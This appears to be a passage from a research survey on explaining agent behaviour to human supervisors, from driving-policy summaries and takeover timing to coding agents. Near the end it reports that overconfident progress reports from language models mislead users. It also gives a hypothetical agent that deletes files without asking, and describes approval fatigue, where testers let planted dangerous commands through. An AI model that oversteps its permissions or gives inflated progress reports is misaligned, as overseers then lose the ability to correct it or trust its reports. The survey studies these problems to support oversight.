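*RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) lets the user name a behaviour, such as swerving, and searches for situations that produce it. An explorer that visits everything would spend most of its time on scenes where nothing goes wrong. The search also favours situations that are likely to occur. Someone testing a car for New York City learns little from its swerve around a farm animal at 60 miles per hour, and more from a smaller swerve at low speed when a pedestrian steps out.

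The method therefore weights each situation, t, by how common it is and how well the result matches the behaviour, b:

P(t | b) ∝ P(b | t) × P(t)

Suppose that a driver asks to see the highway car speed up behind another vehicle. With invented numbers, the search might work out as follows:

| Situation | Share of driving | Match with the behaviour | Share of examples shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck ahead in the leftmost lane | 1% | 0.9 | 89% |
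| Animal running between vehicles | 0.01% | 1.0 | 1% |
| Everything else | 98.99% | 0.001 | 10% |

No program could work through every possible road scene, so RoCUS takes samples. It makes a small random change to the current scene, runs the controller and measures the behaviour. It always moves to the new scene if that has a higher weight, and sometimes moves to one with a lower weight so that it doesn't get stuck. This description assumes that the program is equally likely to propose a change and its reverse. Zhou and colleagues found that the obvious alternative, running many scenes and keeping the most extreme ones, gave either weak examples of the behaviour or strong ones that were all alike, depending on how many scenes they ran.

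They used RoCUS to analyse several kinds of robot controller, most of which did not use reinforcement learning. One had learned to steer from demonstrations, and they found that it mostly passed obstacles on the left, apparently because of chance effects in its data or training. Another controller moved a robot arm and often failed. When they searched for targets that it reached, all were on one side of a divider. They made the arm keep further away from the divider, and it then succeeded on both sides. The researchers made these discoveries themselves, so the results don't show how much an ordinary driver would learn from the examples.

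The idea came from *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), which searched for images that a classifier labels with a chosen level of confidence. Ordinary test sets contained few confident mistakes, and most of those were images that people had labelled wrongly. The search found many more confident mistakes. In one case, a classifier was 97.1% sure that a scene of cubes and cylinders contained a sphere. Its confidence fell to 0.1% when the researchers removed a small red cylinder.

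With ASQ-IT, a driver has to choose the scene, whereas this method lets them ask for "speeding up behind a vehicle" without already suspecting that a particular lane matters. But they still have to think of the behaviour, and someone has to estimate how common each situation is. If that estimate gives trucks in the leftmost lane a probability of zero, the search will never show one there.

### Scenes that may never happen

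A program can also generate a scene from scratch. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) create images of states that meet a stated target, such as one in which the agent treats braking hard as its only option. They apply the method to 50 Atari games and a driving simulator. Frost and colleagues point out that the agent may not be able to reach the states generated this way.

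*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) measured how often GANterfactual-RL, Huber and colleagues' program for altering a scene to change the agent's choice, fails. In a small game about shooting a dragon, 24% of the altered scenes broke the game's rules, and the agent chose the intended action in only 58%. When the agent had trained for a tenth of the usual time, 53% of the scenes broke the rules. This is a serious drawback for finding faults, since faulty agents most need inspection.

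RACCER searches forward from the current state for a series of actions that leads to a suitable scene. It favours short series that the agent would be likely to choose and that lead to the intended action despite chance events. All its scenes followed the rules, but it found one for only about 75% of requests. In most of the remaining cases, a well-trained agent would never have taken the requested action.

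The researchers analysed answers from 121 people. Those who saw RACCER's scenes predicted 76% of the agent's actions correctly, compared with 71% for those given GANterfactual-RL (p = 0.02). The RACCER group was no better at choosing which of two agents suited a given preference (53% correct, compared with 59% for the GANterfactual-RL group, p = 0.65).

RACCER favours actions that the agent would choose, which makes its scenes more typical but steers the search away from unfamiliar states. A state that is unreachable in a simulator may also be common on real roads. If the simulator never puts a truck in the leftmost lane, neither RACCER nor Frost and colleagues' explorer can show that scene unless someone edits the simulator, as Witty and colleagues did with Amidar.

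People can also learn by causing failures themselves. Balali, Hudspeth and colleagues (2023), in *Development and Evaluation of Exploratory Experiences to Facilitate Reasoning About Robotic Systems*, used a table-top model of a hospital to show how a robot navigates by laser. Participants saw that the robot couldn't distinguish two similar corridors and that its laser could miss a glass door or thin table legs. They became better at predicting navigation failures. The hands-on version worked better than videos, though the experimenter's presence may have helped participants concentrate. Exercises like these cover failures that the designers already know about.

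### When an update makes a correct mental model wrong

Suppose the car's maker fixes how it drives in the leftmost lane, but the new version sometimes accelerates towards merging traffic in the rightmost lane. Even if the new version crashes less often overall, a driver who had learned the old fault would be watching the wrong lane.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested the effect of an update using a simulated assistant that labelled objects as defective or not. Participants gained four cents for accepting a correct label, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and could play safe, neither gaining nor losing money. They had to learn which objects the assistant got wrong. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%. People did better if the update introduced no new kinds of error. If it did, they did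 worse than with the old, less accurate version, because they had to learn the assistant's weaknesses again.

The researchers measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. When they retrained classifiers on 5,000 examples instead of 200, the classifiers became more accurate, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%. Developers can improve compatibility by penalizing new errors during training, and the first gains often reduce accuracy only slightly. A driving policy is harder to keep compatible because one changed action can lead the car into situations the old version never encountered.

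### Showing where two policies disagree

PPS can teach a user a changed policy by estimating what the user already believes. A program can also compare the old and new policies directly. *I Don't Think So* describes a program that lets one agent, the leader, control a simulation and checks at every step which action the other would choose. When their choices differ, the second agent takes control for a few steps. The program records the result, returns to the point of disagreement and continues with the leader. It then repeats the process with the roles reversed, because each agent leads the simulation into different situations.

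Many disagreements don't matter. Two cars might overtake a truck on different sides and end up in the same place. The program therefore compares where the agents finish. It rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, takes the highest value in a state as that agent's value for it, and adds the two agents' values together:

V(s) = V_leader(s) + V_other(s)

importance = | V(leader's last state) − V(other agent's last state) |

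Suppose that the old car brakes for merging traffic and the new one accelerates. In this invented example, the new version doesn't recognise the danger it has created:

| State after ten steps | Old version's value | New version's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old car, safely behind the merging vehicle | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| New car, about to hit it | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The importance is 0.3. It would have been 1.1 if the new version had valued the second state at 0.1. Including the old version's valuation helps to expose the fault, but the new version's mistake still makes the scene less likely to appear. A fault that both versions share won't appear at all unless they choose different actions where it occurs.

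In one study, 74 people watched summaries of two Frogger agents and picked the better player. They did significantly better with summaries of the agents' disagreements than with separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries in all three comparisons. Many who saw the HIGHLIGHTS summaries thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed it hopping back and forth between logs. In a second study, 45 people judged which of two highway cars cared more about features such as speed and distance. Disagreement summaries led to significantly better answers for only one of the two pairs, mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. Neither study found a significant difference in confidence.

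*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents (2021)* builds on the same procedure and treats the states the two agents reach as the outcomes of their disagreement.

### Judging whether feedback helped

People who correct an agent may expect it to improve. In October 2025, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether demonstrations help them notice when it gets worse. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected its actions. A program then picked the ready-trained policy that best matched their corrections. This happened five times, and the analysis covered 280 people in four groups:

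- **No demonstration:** participants learned that the agent had changed and had to accept the update.
- **Same board:** they watched the old and new policies on the board where they had given feedback.
- **Random board:** they watched both policies on a randomly chosen board.
- **Salient contrast:** they watched both on the board where the policies' scores differed most.

The last three groups could reject an update. The salient-contrast group judged most accurately which policy was better across 18 boards. People who saw the same board again were better at judging performance on that board.

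| Updates judged correctly | Same board | Salient contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful updates, judged on the feedback board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Harmful updates, judged across all boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |

The same-board group accepted 58% of the updates that made the agent worse overall, even though the researchers had warned them that updates could do harm. Solomon and colleagues attribute this to a default belief that feedback always helps. That may be part of the reason, but the demonstration could also have misled people. The program chose each update to match their corrections on that board, so the new policy may have looked better there. The group without demonstrations can't settle the question, because its members couldn't choose whether to accept an update. Their updates improved the agent's overall performance 65% of the time, so expecting an improvement was often reasonable.

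At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a round for a bonus. The salient-contrast group chose the agent most often, but it differed significantly only from the random-board group (p = 0.02). It was also the only group in which people who relied on the agent had significantly better agents than those who didn't. The groups were similarly satisfied with the demonstrations, and people thought those on the same board showed the effect of their feedback more clearly.

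The program needed the correct scoring rule to find the board with the greatest contrast, and designers may not have such a rule for a real car. One extreme board can also give a false impression of the average. An update that improves 17 boards slightly and ruins one would look harmful if only the ruined board were shown. A driver might still want to see that board before accepting the update.

### A full description or a list of changes

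A car maker could also describe an update in words, explaining either the whole new policy or only how it differs from the old one. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, compared these approaches using decision trees for moving through a maze. Participants memorised a simple rule followed by a character called Alice. They then predicted another character's moves from a complete tree, or from a contrastive one marked "same as Alice" wherever both characters would make the same move. Small trees had four or five endpoints, and large ones nine or ten.

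| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster answers | Felt easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete |
| Large | Large | Complete | No significant difference |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Accuracy did not differ significantly in any condition. The contrastive tree never had a significant advantage, even when it was much smaller, perhaps because people had to remember Alice's rule as well as read the tree. The videos of disagreements avoid this problem because they show both policies at once. A contrastive tree might still be better for a policy whose full tree wouldn't fit on a screen, but the experiment didn't test such a policy.

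Narayanan and colleagues excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing practice questions, so the results come from people who were fairly comfortable with the task. Of those who remained, 98% remembered Alice's rule when the researchers checked. Drivers may know their old car much less well. If they never learned that it accelerates towards trucks in the leftmost lane, they will not learn from "same as before" that the new version does too.

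## Taking control in time, and what each family costs the user

A driver can know which lane the highway car drives badly in and still take the wheel too late. Studying the car beforehand takes up the driver's free time, while explanations during a drive take attention from the road, sometimes in the last seconds before a crash.

### When a takeover is worth its cost

Menkes and colleagues model the driver's decision as a termination Markov decision process. Besides the usual states, actions and rewards, it includes fixed policies for the agent and the human, the length of a takeover, h, and the penalty for it, c. At each step, the human looks at the current state and may suspend the agent. After a suspension, the human acts for h steps, the team loses c points, and the agent resumes.

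They suggest treating a takeover as an "option", the standard term in reinforcement learning for a course of action that lasts several steps. Let V(s) be the most that the team can expect to earn from state s onwards if the human makes the best decision every time. It is the larger of these two values:

agent continues: E[ R₁ + γV(s₁) ]

human takes over: E[ R₁ + γR₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹R_h + γʰV(s_h) ] − c

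Here s₁ and s_h are the states after one step and after h steps. The human should take over when the expected gain is greater than c. The value of letting the agent continue includes the chance to take over later, so waiting can be better if a later takeover would still work.

Suppose the car is closing on a truck in the leftmost lane, and this is the last step at which braking can prevent a crash. With the rewards from the first highway example, taking over is worth 10 points before subtracting c, if the car then stays out of trouble, and letting it accelerate is worth −79.1. The takeover gains 89.1 points, so it is well worth making if c is 5. However, the driver has to leave the lane before handing back control, or the car will accelerate towards the truck again.

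A driver who is unsure what the car will do can multiply the gain from taking over by the probability that the car will accelerate, then compare the result with the cost. With a cost of 5, taking over is worthwhile whenever that probability is above 5.6%. Someone who knows only that the car is bad in one lane out of four would put the probability at 25% behind every truck, and should take over every time. If trucks are equally common in every lane, learning which lane is bad would save this driver three takeovers out of four. A driver who is 99% sure that the car will brake would leave it in control, and would crash if it accelerated.

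Menkes and colleagues adapted the idea from Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, where the agent is the one that has to learn. A human observer watches it train and can end the run. The observer's dissatisfaction builds up, and the probability of stopping the agent at step t is

P(stop) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − C))

where C is the total cost of everything the agent has done so far and b sets the observer's patience. If b is 3, the probability is 5% when the total cost is zero, 50% when it is 3 and 88% when it is 5. The agent never sees these costs. It estimates them from when the observer stops it and when the observer lets it continue. An agent can learn to avoid behaviour that people dislike in this way, but an observer who doesn't notice a fault gives it no reason to change.

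### Summaries made for takeover decisions

Menkes and colleagues argue that it may not be feasible to explain every state in real time and expect the user to decide immediately whether to intervene. They didn't test this, but it is why they show people a summary of the agent's driving beforehand. They propose three scores for choosing the summary, all based on how much a program can learn from it.

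For two of the scores, they train one group of neural networks to estimate the agent's Q-values from all the recordings, and another group to do so from the summary alone. The uncertainty score is the variance among the summary-trained networks divided by the variance among those trained on all the recordings, averaged over other recordings. A lower score is better. The reconstruction score is the average squared difference between the two groups' mean estimates.

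The likelihood score doesn't use Q-values. A classifier learns from the summary to predict the agent's actions, and the researchers then test it on recordings it has not seen:

score = (1/|D|) Σ log P(a|s)

Here D is the set of test cases, and P(a|s) is the probability the classifier gave to the action the agent took. Suppose the summary shows the car braking for trucks in three lanes, and the classifier gives the agent's acceleration in the fourth a probability of 5%. That case contributes −3.0 to the sum. If adding a clip from the fourth lane raises the probability to 80%, the case contributes only −0.2. The clip can therefore be worth including even if the scene looks unimportant judging by the agent's Q-values.

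The likelihood score averages over driving as it normally occurs, so it still favours common situations, which is Menkes and colleagues' criticism of an earlier method. The uncertainty score could also work against their aim of including complex scenes, because easy states may dominate the average. For example, an easy state with variances of 0.1 and 0.01 has a ratio of 10, while a hard one with variances of 8 and 4 has a ratio of 2.

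There are far too many possible summaries to score them all, so the researchers use a genetic algorithm. It starts with random sets of recordings. In each round, it keeps some of the best sets, mixes recordings from pairs of good sets and adds new random ones.

Their main study had 160 participants and used only the likelihood score. The car followed a well-trained policy in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it repeated a single action, either accelerating or slowing down. Each participant watched a summary of five recordings with either a high or a low score. They then saw ten pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take control. In five of the pairs, the car was about to act badly in one of the scenes. The other five had no clear answer, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

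People who had seen a high-scoring summary chose correctly more often (p = 0.02), which is direct evidence that the choice of examples affects takeover decisions. But the scenes were paused, so participants didn't have to decide quickly. They also knew from each question that one of two scenes might require them to take over, whereas a real driver has to notice the danger without a prompt. The study didn't include a group that received live explanations or a group that saw no summary. Since the fault affected a whole lane, it was probably common in the recordings, which suits the likelihood score. A fault limited to one kind of traffic would be harder to catch.

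In an earlier pilot, participants watched a summary and tried to pick out the same agent from others that drove very differently. If the summary contained a collision, they tended to match it with scenes that also contained collisions, regardless of the cars' speeds and lane changes. A dramatic clip could convince a driver that the car crashes a lot without teaching them where it crashes. Participants also found seven recordings too long, which is partly why the main study used five.

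### How long drivers take to react

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. These times ran from a request to take over, or a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, and individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. In highly urgent situations the average was 2.25 seconds.

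Some of the studies compared two conditions directly:

| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Long time available, compared with short | +1.35 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate, compared with an unexpected one | −0.54 s |
| Request with sound, compared with a visual one alone | −1.41 s |
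| Any request, compared with none | −0.58 s |

The results for anticipation and sound each come from five or fewer studies. Drivers took over faster the second time and responded faster when they expected a request, which suggests that preparation helps. However, these drivers had practised taking over or knew when a request might come, which is different from studying where the car drives badly.

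The newest review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), covers 100 articles and includes data from real cars. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds to take control, with averages for individual manufacturers ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These were likely mostly professional test drivers, so ordinary drivers would probably be slower.

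Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. Liang and colleagues list an experiment in which young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic, with standard deviations of 0.97 and 1.17. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common shape for reaction times, about 8% in light traffic and 29% in heavy traffic would have needed more than four seconds. But they had seven seconds available, and people tend to react faster when they have less time.

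These studies stop timing when the driver first brakes or steers, but the car still has to slow down or change course after that. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend giving drivers the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. In ten studies that recommended how long drivers should have, the recommendation exceeded the typical takeover time by 6.00 seconds on average. Eight of the ten recommended the longest time they had tested or an even longer one, so this average isn't a measured minimum. One experiment that compared several buffers found four seconds enough to meet its safety target.

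Earlier warnings leave drivers more time to spare. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) cites evidence that each extra second of warning adds only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover time. A driver warned ten seconds ahead instead of four would use less than two of the six extra seconds. But Liang and colleagues caution that drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm.

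Almost all of this research is about cars that issue a request for the driver to take over. Only 34 of the 520 averages Zhang and colleagues collected came from conditions without a request. The highway car wouldn't issue a takeover request in the leftmost lane, because accelerating there is the correct action under its policy.

### Four seconds before a crash

An explanation can come too late. Suppose the car will hit a truck in four seconds, and a driver needs three seconds to read and understand an explanation and two more to react. A driver who waits for the explanation before acting will be a second too late, while one who already knows about the fault needs only the two seconds to react. Holding a phone would add about 1.3 seconds, based on the average difference that Zhang and colleagues found.

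| Driver | Reading | Reacting | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared, reads the explanation | 3 s | 2 s | −1 s |
| Prepared | 0 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Prepared, holding a phone | 0 s | 3.3 s | 0.7 s |

The driver needs enough time left to stop the car from hitting the truck. If the gap is 40 metres and is closing at 10 metres per second, hard braking (8 metres per second squared) needs about 6 metres to bring the car down to the truck's speed. The prepared driver starts to brake with 20 metres left, and the driver with the phone starts with less than 7 metres left. These figures assume a constant closing speed before braking, so an accelerating car would leave less room.

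Some online explanations could still leave the driver enough time. A driver can read a practised warning word in much less than three seconds, and the car in Du and colleagues' simulator explained its actions seven seconds beforehand. An unprepared driver who needs five seconds would then have two left. The highway car could announce just as early that it was about to speed up, but the driver would still have to realise that this was a mistake.

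A prepared driver can act before the last four seconds begin. If they know about the leftmost lane, they could take control when the car enters it, even if the nearest truck is far ahead. Under Huang and colleagues' rule, users should take control where they see a danger that the policy doesn't detect. This works only if they recognise the danger early enough to act.

### Fifteen minutes beforehand or six seconds at a time

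*AutoPreview* (Shen, Wijayaratne and colleagues, 2021) divides ways of learning about an agent into "online interaction" and "offline introspection", which match the two families more closely than Gyevnar and Towers' division into debugging and teaming. Shen and colleagues note that real-time explanations respond to what is happening on the road, but can't protect people who don't yet understand the agent well enough. Offline methods take extra effort, which people tend to avoid. In their survey, 59.1% of respondents rarely or never read the release notes for a car's software, although 77.3% said they would like a tool for previewing an autopilot before buying or using it.

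A second illustrative calculation compares the time each family takes. Fifteen minutes of study takes as long as 150 live explanations of six seconds each. If the car gives five explanations per drive, study takes less time overall after 30 drives. A person who rents the car for a weekend might never reach that point, while a commuter could reach it in three weeks.

This gives every second equal weight. Studying for fifteen minutes at home doesn't distract anyone from driving, whereas live explanations can, just as they slowed down expert Minecraft players. But live explanations also reach people who would never sit down to study.

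Both calculations also leave out several things that could change the result:

- **Forgetting.** Narayan tested people's memory of a policy only a day or so after they had learned it, and a driver may not need the knowledge for months. A five-minute refresher would take as long as another 50 live explanations.
- **Policy updates.** If the car's maker releases an update after 20 drives, the original 15 minutes will not have paid off. Watching a comparison of the old and new policies, like those that Solomon and colleagues tested, takes more time.
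- **Rare events.** Live explanations depend on what happens during the drive. If one in every thousand is about a truck in the leftmost lane, a driver who hears 150 of them has only a 14% chance of hearing about it. A summary can show the scene before the first drive, provided that the program selects it.
- **Lapses of attention.** Someone can know about the leftmost lane perfectly well and not notice that the car has moved into it.

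The size of the possible harm matters more than any of these. Preventing one crash would justify far more than 15 minutes of study, so a break-even calculation based on time alone is useful only for comparing methods that are about equally safe.

### Adding reasons to a summary

Several experiments combine summaries of a whole policy with explanations of single decisions. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) added saliency maps to video summaries of three Ms. Pacman agents. Participants saw either typical moments or important ones chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without the maps. They picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent, and chose which of two agents they would want to play for them. The researchers excluded a few of the 133 participants for barely watching the videos.

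| Summary | Score for picking the right objects | Chose the better agent (chance: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Typical moments with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Clips of important moments significantly improved the object scores with and without saliency maps, but significantly improved the choice of agent only without maps (p = 0.014). Saliency maps made no significant difference to either task. There was weak evidence that they helped people choose between agents when the clips showed typical moments (p = 0.062) and describe the agents' strategies when the clips showed important ones (p = 0.088).

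Participants mentioned the maps in fewer than a third of their reasons, so many seem to have made little use of them. Some people in the pilot studies thought an agent with widely spread attention must be considering more information, but it had not yet learned what was important. The maps also changed as the video played, which made them hard to follow.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) replaced the maps with reward bars. They showed the bars next to still images so that people had time to read them. After exclusions, 127 people judged the priorities of four highway cars and 159 judged those of three Ms. Pacman agents. For each pair of rewards, such as speed and driving in the right-hand lane, participants said which one the agent preferred or whether it was indifferent.

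The bars significantly improved accuracy in both tasks. Choosing important moments helped only in Ms. Pacman, and only among people who didn't see the bars. Overall, when people saw the bars, important moments were no better than typical ones. The combination of important moments and bars may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. For a car that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people who saw the bars were right 55% of the time with important moments and 44% with typical ones. The confidence intervals overlapped a good deal, so the difference may be due to chance.

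The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the bars, because everyone shown the bars saw still images, while everyone else watched videos. The task also suited the bars, as it did in the COViz studies.

*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on safety. It draws the policy as a graph in which each node is a group of similar states and each arrow is an action, and it labels each node with the estimated reward and the estimated risk of breaking a safety rule. In a user study, people understood the agents about equally well with or without these estimates, and both versions of the graph worked better than explanations of single decisions.

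These experiments compare the contents of explanations and provide little evidence about when to give them. Huber and colleagues and Septon and colleagues let all their participants study the agents without having to supervise them, so even the saliency maps and reward bars, which explain single decisions, were part of offline introspection. To test timing, researchers could tell one group of drivers about the leftmost lane the day before, tell another group as the car enters it, and count how many in each group take over before a crash.

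### Studying first and getting alerts later

AutoPreview lets people study a car's autopilot policy while they drive. The manufacturer trains a second policy to imitate the autopilot and describe its actions in terms such as "change lane". This second policy runs in the driver's car without controlling it, and displays what the autopilot would do. A driver following a truck in the leftmost lane at a safe distance might see "accelerate" on the display, and learn about this fault in the autopilot without being put in danger by it. Since the autopilot isn't operating, this is offline introspection even though it happens on the road.

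In a pilot study, ten people watched three-minute driving videos and then predicted when the autopilot would change lane in eight new scenes. Five had watched the autopilot drive. The other five had watched another driver, with arrows showing when the autopilot would have changed lane. The group that saw arrows was off by an average of 1.00 second, and the group that watched the autopilot by 1.51 seconds (p < 0.05), although the arrow group was slightly less confident. With five people per group, this is only a hint that the method works. Shen and colleagues wrote the rules by hand for both the autopilot and the imitation of it that produced the arrows, so the imitation was accurate. A trained imitation could miss a rare fault and leave the driver falsely reassured.

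Study could also make later explanations shorter. The highway car's driver could learn about the fault in the leftmost lane beforehand, and the car could play a tone whenever it enters that lane. The driver would already know what the tone means and would have nothing to read. The tone could also help a driver who had forgotten the fault or was looking at a phone. It would depend only on the car's position, so mistakes in the car's Q-values wouldn't affect it. However, somebody has to find the fault first, and drivers might take silence in the other lanes as a sign of safety.

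Some evidence supports keeping such alerts rare. In a pilot for *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), eight graduate students played a cooking game with an agent that explained itself continuously. They said they concentrated on the game and didn't process the messages. The researchers then had the agent explain itself mainly at important moments, such as when it was about to add the last onion to a soup.

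Woods, Grushin and colleagues (2024) propose calling on a person only for critical decisions in *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality*. Before deployment, a program runs Grushin and colleagues' test of random actions in many states and builds a table of safety margins from the results. A safety margin is the number of random actions an agent can probably take before it loses more than a chosen amount of reward. During operation, the agent estimates how critical the current state is and uses that estimate to look up the margin, which is much faster than running new simulations.

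They write that looking at the lowest 5% of margins could prevent 47% of an agent's losses in Beamrider. This appears to be the higher of the two figures Grushin and colleagues reported for moments just before an agent's death. Nobody took over at those moments, so we don't know how many deaths a person could have prevented. The quick estimate would also repeat any mistakes in the highway car's predictions, so the driver might get no alert behind the truck.

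An agent can also learn when to ask for help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot that explores tunnels to decide at each step whether to continue or alert a remote operator, who can direct it to a new position. They used data from 134 simulated runs, along with simulated help based on how 27 people had behaved in an earlier study. The robot gains a point when it explores new ground and loses one when it doesn't. When it asks for help and then makes progress, it earns

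1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−newly explored area))

When the agent asks for help, it loses a point if the help leads to no progress, or if it gets no help and manages by itself. If it gets no help and stays stuck, it gains a point because it was right to ask.

The formula gives more than 6 points for any progress after an operator steps in, even if the robot would have managed alone. Despite this incentive to ask for help, the learned policy raised fewer unnecessary alerts than a robot with a fixed rule, which asked when it had barely moved for 12 seconds or found no new ground for 10 seconds. The learned policy also explored more efficiently and reduced the operators' workload. It gave novices more support without making experts perform worse. Jiang and colleagues tested it in simulation and with people supervising a physical robot.

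A car approaching a truck can't wait for an answer as a stuck robot often can. Lack of progress, the robot's sign that it needs help, also wouldn't reveal the car's problem, because the car makes excellent progress until it crashes. The car would have to use records of what happened after earlier decisions to learn when to ask for help. If these included crashes in the leftmost lane, it could learn to alert the driver when it enters that lane, even though its driving policy doesn't detect a problem.

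## Language-model agents: progress reports and tests before use

Many people now supervise agents that work mainly in text. A coding agent, for example, is a language model with tools for reading and editing files and running commands. Developers first train the model to predict text from a very large collection, then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards for results such as working code.

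Suppose a coding agent tidies up software projects. It normally asks before deleting a file it doesn't recognise, but if its instructions include "don't interrupt me", it deletes the file without asking. The terms used for the highway car also apply to this agent. Its state is all the text it has to work from, including the instructions, the conversation, the files it has opened and the output of its commands. An action is a message or a command, and a trajectory is the transcript of a session.

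Many of the methods are harder to apply to language-model agents. A driver can check four lanes one by one, but nobody can list every text that a coding agent might read. Users usually have no Q-values, so they can't rank moments by importance as HIGHLIGHTS does. Entropy is a poor substitute because a language model's probabilities apply to words, so entropy can be high even when the model is only choosing between two wordings of the same decision, such as "Shall I delete this?" and "May I remove this?"

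Users also cannot be expected to predict an agent's exact output. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a news summary that a reader might correctly expect to mention the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics, without being able to predict the wording. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that from one run to the next, the same model can give different answers to the same input and explain them differently. Users therefore have to predict what kind of thing the agent will do and how often.

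On the other hand, a language model can answer questions about its situation. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asked models for probabilities as well as decisions, then used the probabilities to predict held-out decisions. This worked much better for more capable models. A user could similarly ask the coding agent how likely a project is to need a certain file, which would give a rough idea of the risk of deleting it.

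### Plans, progress reports and approval requests

A coding agent's explanations during operation can include a plan, progress reports, its visible reasoning and requests to approve particular actions. If the plan includes "remove unused files", the user can object before the agent deletes any.

People seem to examine a coding agent's plans more carefully than its requests to approve a single action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of these requests. However, a plan contains more to disagree with, and some users may reject one because they have changed their minds about what they want. The figures also don't show whether people who approve a plan can predict what the agent will do next.

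Approving 97% of requests could be reasonable if nearly all of them are harmless. To find out whether people notice the harmful ones, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published the results in support of a product change that replaced most approval requests with an automatic check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. But the stakes were the same throughout a session, so low stakes don't explain why people became less careful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of care "approval fatigue". Constant explanations can overload drivers in much the same way.

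A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users do so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned when to step in, or they may be giving the agent harder tasks, in which more goes wrong.

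An agent's progress reports may be too optimistic. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models could predict their own success. All of the models were overconfident, and several became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. Newer models may do better. Still, a message that the job is nearly finished is weak evidence that it is going well, and a user would learn more from the output of a test or a list of deleted files.

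### Predicting an answer from an explanation

Researchers use a test called counterfactual simulatability to find out whether an explanation helps people predict a model's behaviour. A reader sees a question with the model's answer and explanation, then predicts how the model will answer a related question. The researchers compare the prediction with the model's actual answer.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, and a reader would expect GPT-4 to also answer yes when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there. GPT-4 answered no, so the reader's prediction would count as wrong.

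Chen and colleagues' score, precision, is the share of predictions that are right, like Qian and Unhelkar's K, but it counts only the related questions that the explanation gives the reader a basis for answering. In 2023, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on tasks with two possible answers. Explanations that people found more plausible were not more precise, so training a model to write explanations that people like might not make the model easier to predict.

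Precision doesn't show how well the reader would have done without the explanation. Newer studies, including *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), therefore collect one prediction without the explanation and another with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the difference into a score:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

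For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%.

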